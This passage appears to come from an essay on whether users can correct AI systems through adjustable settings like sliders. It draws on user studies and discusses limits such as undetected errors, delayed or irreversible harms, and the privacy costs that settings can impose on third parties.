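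Zhang and colleagues' user study supports this defence for writing tasks. Their system turns phrases in a prompt into *widgets*, on-screen controls such as sliders and menus. Twelve people tried to reproduce given versions of an email and an explanation, using widgets for one task and typed instructions for the other. Each version had four target qualities, such as a formal tone or a particular audience. Participants achieved an average of 3.61 of the four qualities with widgets and 3.31 without them, a small but statistically significant improvement.

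Participants also used the sliders as the defence predicts. Across the study, including a session of free writing, they created 277 sliders and adjusted them 659 times, an average of more than twice per slider. One participant first set "professional" to the maximum to see how far it would go, then chose a value in between. A user who experiments like this doesn't need to know beforehand what the numbers mean.

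The study tested only 12 people, all of whom used chatbots every day. Its main tasks gave them a target, so the scores measure how well people can reach a goal, not whether they can work out what they want. Unlike the ordinary chat, the widget system also highlighted the words each control had affected and kept a map of earlier versions, so sliders alone might have helped less.

To correct a setting, users also need the slider to respond in proportion to how far they move it. With moral weights in Llama's prompt, a user could lower the slider from 90 to 70 and see hardly any difference, then move it from 60 to 40 and get nearly the opposite reasoning. They would have trouble finding a middle position. The methods from Zhang and colleagues and from Yuan and colleagues could therefore help even when a user's values are uncertain, because they make the effect of each correction easier to predict.

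Sometimes people can't tell that the result is wrong. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ranked feeds by a single value, participants knew which value to look for and had read its definition, but they still picked the wrong one of two feeds in 23.9% of trials. An ordinary user has only one feed to look at and may never notice the posts that a bad setting has ranked too low to be seen.

Users get too little practice with decisions that rarely arise. A passenger might set the self-driving car's knob, go years without an accident in which it matters, and have no more reason to trust the setting than on the first day. Simulated accidents would provide some feedback, but the passenger would be judging imagined consequences, and wording and comparison affect such judgments.

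Corrections also help less when the harm appears late, such as when sharing medical information produces a helpful answer now but causes harm years later. A system can reduce this risk by keeping the sensitive step reversible for as long as possible, for instance by working on a private copy and asking before it sends anything. The user can then make a correction in time, but still has to foresee the harm.

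After an irreversible action, a correction can protect only future cases. An assistant can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't make someone forget a secret. For irreversible actions, asking the user about the specific case is much better than relying on a stored number, because even a small chance of doing something the user didn't want may be much worse than taking a few seconds of their attention.

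When a setting affects other people, the user may see the result and have no reason to change it. For example, if an assistant reads messages from the user's partner and finds a good gift, the user is happy with the result and leaves the slider where it is. The partner has lost some privacy, may never find out, and can't change the setting.
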